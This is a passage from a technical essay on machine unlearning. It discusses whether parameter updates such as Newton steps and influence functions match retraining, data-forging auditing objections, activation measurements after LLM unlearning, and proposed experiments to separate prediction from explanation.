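Even in fixed coordinates, different parameter changes can have the same effect on a network's outputs. Suppose a network computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x), both weights are 2, and unlearning has to halve the output for positive x. It can halve w₁, halve w₂ or divide both by √2. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) formally describes such alternatives as surfaces in parameter space along which a network's predictions on a set of inputs stay the same. An update that matches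 the retrained model's outputs on those inputs can end anywhere on the surface for those outputs.

A match in the parameters would be much stronger evidence, because identical parameters give identical internal activations as well as identical outputs. But retraining starts from fresh parameters, so it never makes the move that the Hessian describes, in which θ₂ rises from −1 to compensate. The couplings can explain the relative positions of two minima, but they don't describe what happened during retraining.

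Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, go further and argue that no one can tell from a model's parameters whether it has unlearned anything. In the three-point example, suppose a is replaced with the point (2, 0), with target 4.5. Training on that point, b and c gives (2, −1), exactly the same parameters as training with a. Someone who has only the parameters therefore can't tell whether a was in the data.

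Each step of training a network averages the gradients of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues show that one can often find a batch without the deleted example that gives nearly the same step as a batch with it. For a small network on MNIST, with batches of 1,000 images, the two steps differed by about 0.000001. The existing model could then count as one trained without the example, and a company could claim to have unlearned the example without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that an outsider has to check that the company ran that algorithm.

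Later papers dispute how serious this is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that the errors in such substitutions are often several orders of magnitude larger than the errors from repeating a computation, so an auditor could notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn point has a vanishingly small chance of working as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data. A simpler reply is that the usual standard for unlearning is the model that ordinary training on the retained set would produce, which excludes training on a carefully chosen sequence of batches.

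I think these replies defend using the Newton step as a prediction, because it starts from a known forget set and doesn't have to infer the training history from the parameters. But the argument by Thudi and colleagues counts against treating closeness to a retrained model as proof of forgetting. Certified removal avoids part of this problem by comparing procedures instead of single models, though someone still has to verify which procedure ran.

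The retrained model may also be less well defined than it seems. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that language models put through the same training stages in different orders end up with different internal states and respond differently to unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Its impossibility result doesn't cover methods that use the retained set, such as a Newton step. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical test of independence on the outputs, which an auditor could check, instead of a comparison with a retrained model.

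### What changes inside a language model

Measuring a model's internal activations can reveal differences that don't appear in its answers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared language models before unlearning, after it and after a short period of relearning. For each layer, they measured how far the activations had shifted in the plane of the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. The average shift across layers is the PCA distance. They also measured how similar the layers' activation patterns were overall, and used a diagonal Fisher matrix to measure how sensitive the loss was to each parameter.

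After a single unlearning request, the internal measures barely changed, and relearning often restored most of the lost accuracy. The next table shows results for Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, after 100 successive requests using gradient ascent. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | Forget-set accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
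|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

The last two models are both nearly useless after unlearning, so their accuracy is similar, but the PCA distance distinguishes them before any relearning.

Relearning used the forget set, so some of the recovery could be new learning. But at a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on the retained set also rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, close to its original 65.5%, even though the relearning data contained no retained examples. Much of what the model knew must have survived the unlearning.

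Lasting removal without wide damage was hard to find. A method that updates only influential parameters came closest. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%, but retained accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. Relearning on unrelated data was also an easier test than the main experiments, where even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

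Xu and colleagues suggest that small updates mostly affect a model's outputs one layer at a time, while large ones also affect them through products of updates in many layers. A quadratic model could miss those higher-order effects. They offer this as an intuition and don't measure the separate terms. None of the methods they list is a Newton step or an influence-function update, and they measure distance from the original model, not from a retrained one. Their results show that accuracy is a poor indicator of what changed inside a model, but the researchers don't test whether the Hessian predicts the change.

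### Averaging over nearby parameters

A degenerate minimum is part of a nearly flat region, and a quadratic expansion around one point may describe that region badly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse Hessian with statistics gathered from many nearby parameter settings. It gives each setting θ a probability proportional to

exp(−L_D(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

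so settings with a low loss near the trained parameters θ* are the most likely. The constant γ controls how tightly the settings cluster around θ*.

Let φ be any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test example. If training example i has weight β and loss ℓᵢ, differentiating the average of φ with respect to β gives

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

The covariance is positive when settings that fit example i badly also tend to have a high φ. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the average of φ equals the covariance.

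In the three-point example with γ = 0, the covariance between the loss on a and θ₂ is 1/3, which is exactly how far the influence function moves θ₂. More generally, if the loss is close to quadratic, the leading term of the covariance is the influence function with damping γ, and the other terms reflect the shape of the loss beyond its slope.

Those other terms can matter. Suppose the data consist only of a and b, which the parameters (3, −3) fit exactly. As before, the influence function predicts no change when a is removed. Under the covariance method with γ = 0, the model's prediction for a has a variance of 1, so the loss on a has a variance of 1/2. The method therefore predicts that removing a will raise the average loss on a by 1/2, because the parameters can then spread out. It still predicts no change in the average prediction for a, so it shows that a was constraining the model but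 does not identify the retrained model.

The evidence so far is mixed. The paper tested the method by retraining a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The method's linear datamodeling scores were about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher with less data and slightly lower with more, but they varied a lot between seeds. On Pythia-14M, the method scored 0.11, about half of EK-FAC's 0.221 and also below the 0.198 of plain gradient similarity.

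The compute required depends on how many scores one needs. The covariance method must run the model on all the training and test examples of interest for each sampled setting, whereas EK-FAC does most of its computation once and can reuse the results. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the ResNet. On the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 test cases, the covariance method was about 100 times faster, but its accuracy was not checked there because retraining would have taken too much compute.

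Sampling is also difficult because the method relies on noisy gradient steps to visit each parameter setting about as often as its probability implies, and the usual guarantees of this may not hold for networks. The choice of γ brings back the coordinate problem, because it penalises distance in the original parameters. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the listed settings correspond to damping of 50 on the Hessian of the average loss. In the network with 7,861 parameters described earlier, at most about ten eigenvalues could exceed 50. To first order, the method should then behave much like gradient similarity, yet it scored higher. The gain could come from the steepest directions, the higher-order terms or details of the sampler, and the paper doesn't separate these.

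Defenders of the quadratic model can therefore point out that the richer method hasn't yet predicted retraining clearly better. The richer method also explains less about parameters, because a covariance combines all their interactions into one number. Someone could set φ to a single parameter and predict its displacement, as in the three-point calculation above, but the experiments tested only predictions of losses.

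### Tests that would separate prediction from explanation

As the three-point example shows, comparing the predicted and actual displacement along each eigenvector would show where an update went wrong, which the total distance to the retrained model does not.

| Step | Along the steep direction | Along the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or Newton step | −0.20 | −2.23 |
| Influence function | −0.07 | −0.74 |
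| Diagonal step | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The influence function falls short by the same proportion in both directions, whereas the diagonal step goes more than twice as far as it should in the steep direction and less than half as far in the flat one. In a network, retraining would have to start from the trained parameters or use the original seed, because otherwise it could end at an unrelated minimum. The comparison should also leave out directions that don't affect any output. Basu and colleagues compared the lengths of predicted and actual changes, and Zhang and colleagues measured the total distance, so neither group compared the changes direction by direction. Wang and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from their estimates, but they scored predicted losses, not displacement.

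A test of the couplings themselves would delete the Hessian's off-diagonal entries and keep the step length fixed, since a diagonal step might otherwise do worse only because it is too long or too short. With a step length of 1, the full Newton direction lowers the retained loss in the example from 1 to 0.31, and the diagonal direction lowers it to 0.5. The network comparisons above came close to this test, but McKinney and colleagues matched updates by their divergence on the retained set instead of their length, and Hong and colleagues scored influence estimates instead of updates. Repeating such a test in rescaled coordinates would show how much of the benefit comes from the network itself and how much from the way its weights are parameterized.

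The most direct test of the quadratic explanation would be to hold the parameters that supposedly compensate at their old values, retrain the others, and compare the resulting rise in the retained loss with the quadratic prediction. The test would need a control group of parameters with equally large predicted movements but weak couplings to the rest. Existing experiments restrict updates for other reasons. Bao and colleagues, for example, updated only selected parts of a network, but they didn't fix the parameters predicted to compensate while retraining the rest.

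Even a successful intervention would explain only how the parameters depend on one another. One could connect that to what the model has forgotten by applying Xu and colleagues' measurements to a model after a Newton-type update and to a retrained model. Fine-tuning data such as TOFU would make this feasible, since McKinney and colleagues have already retrained models without some of its author profiles.
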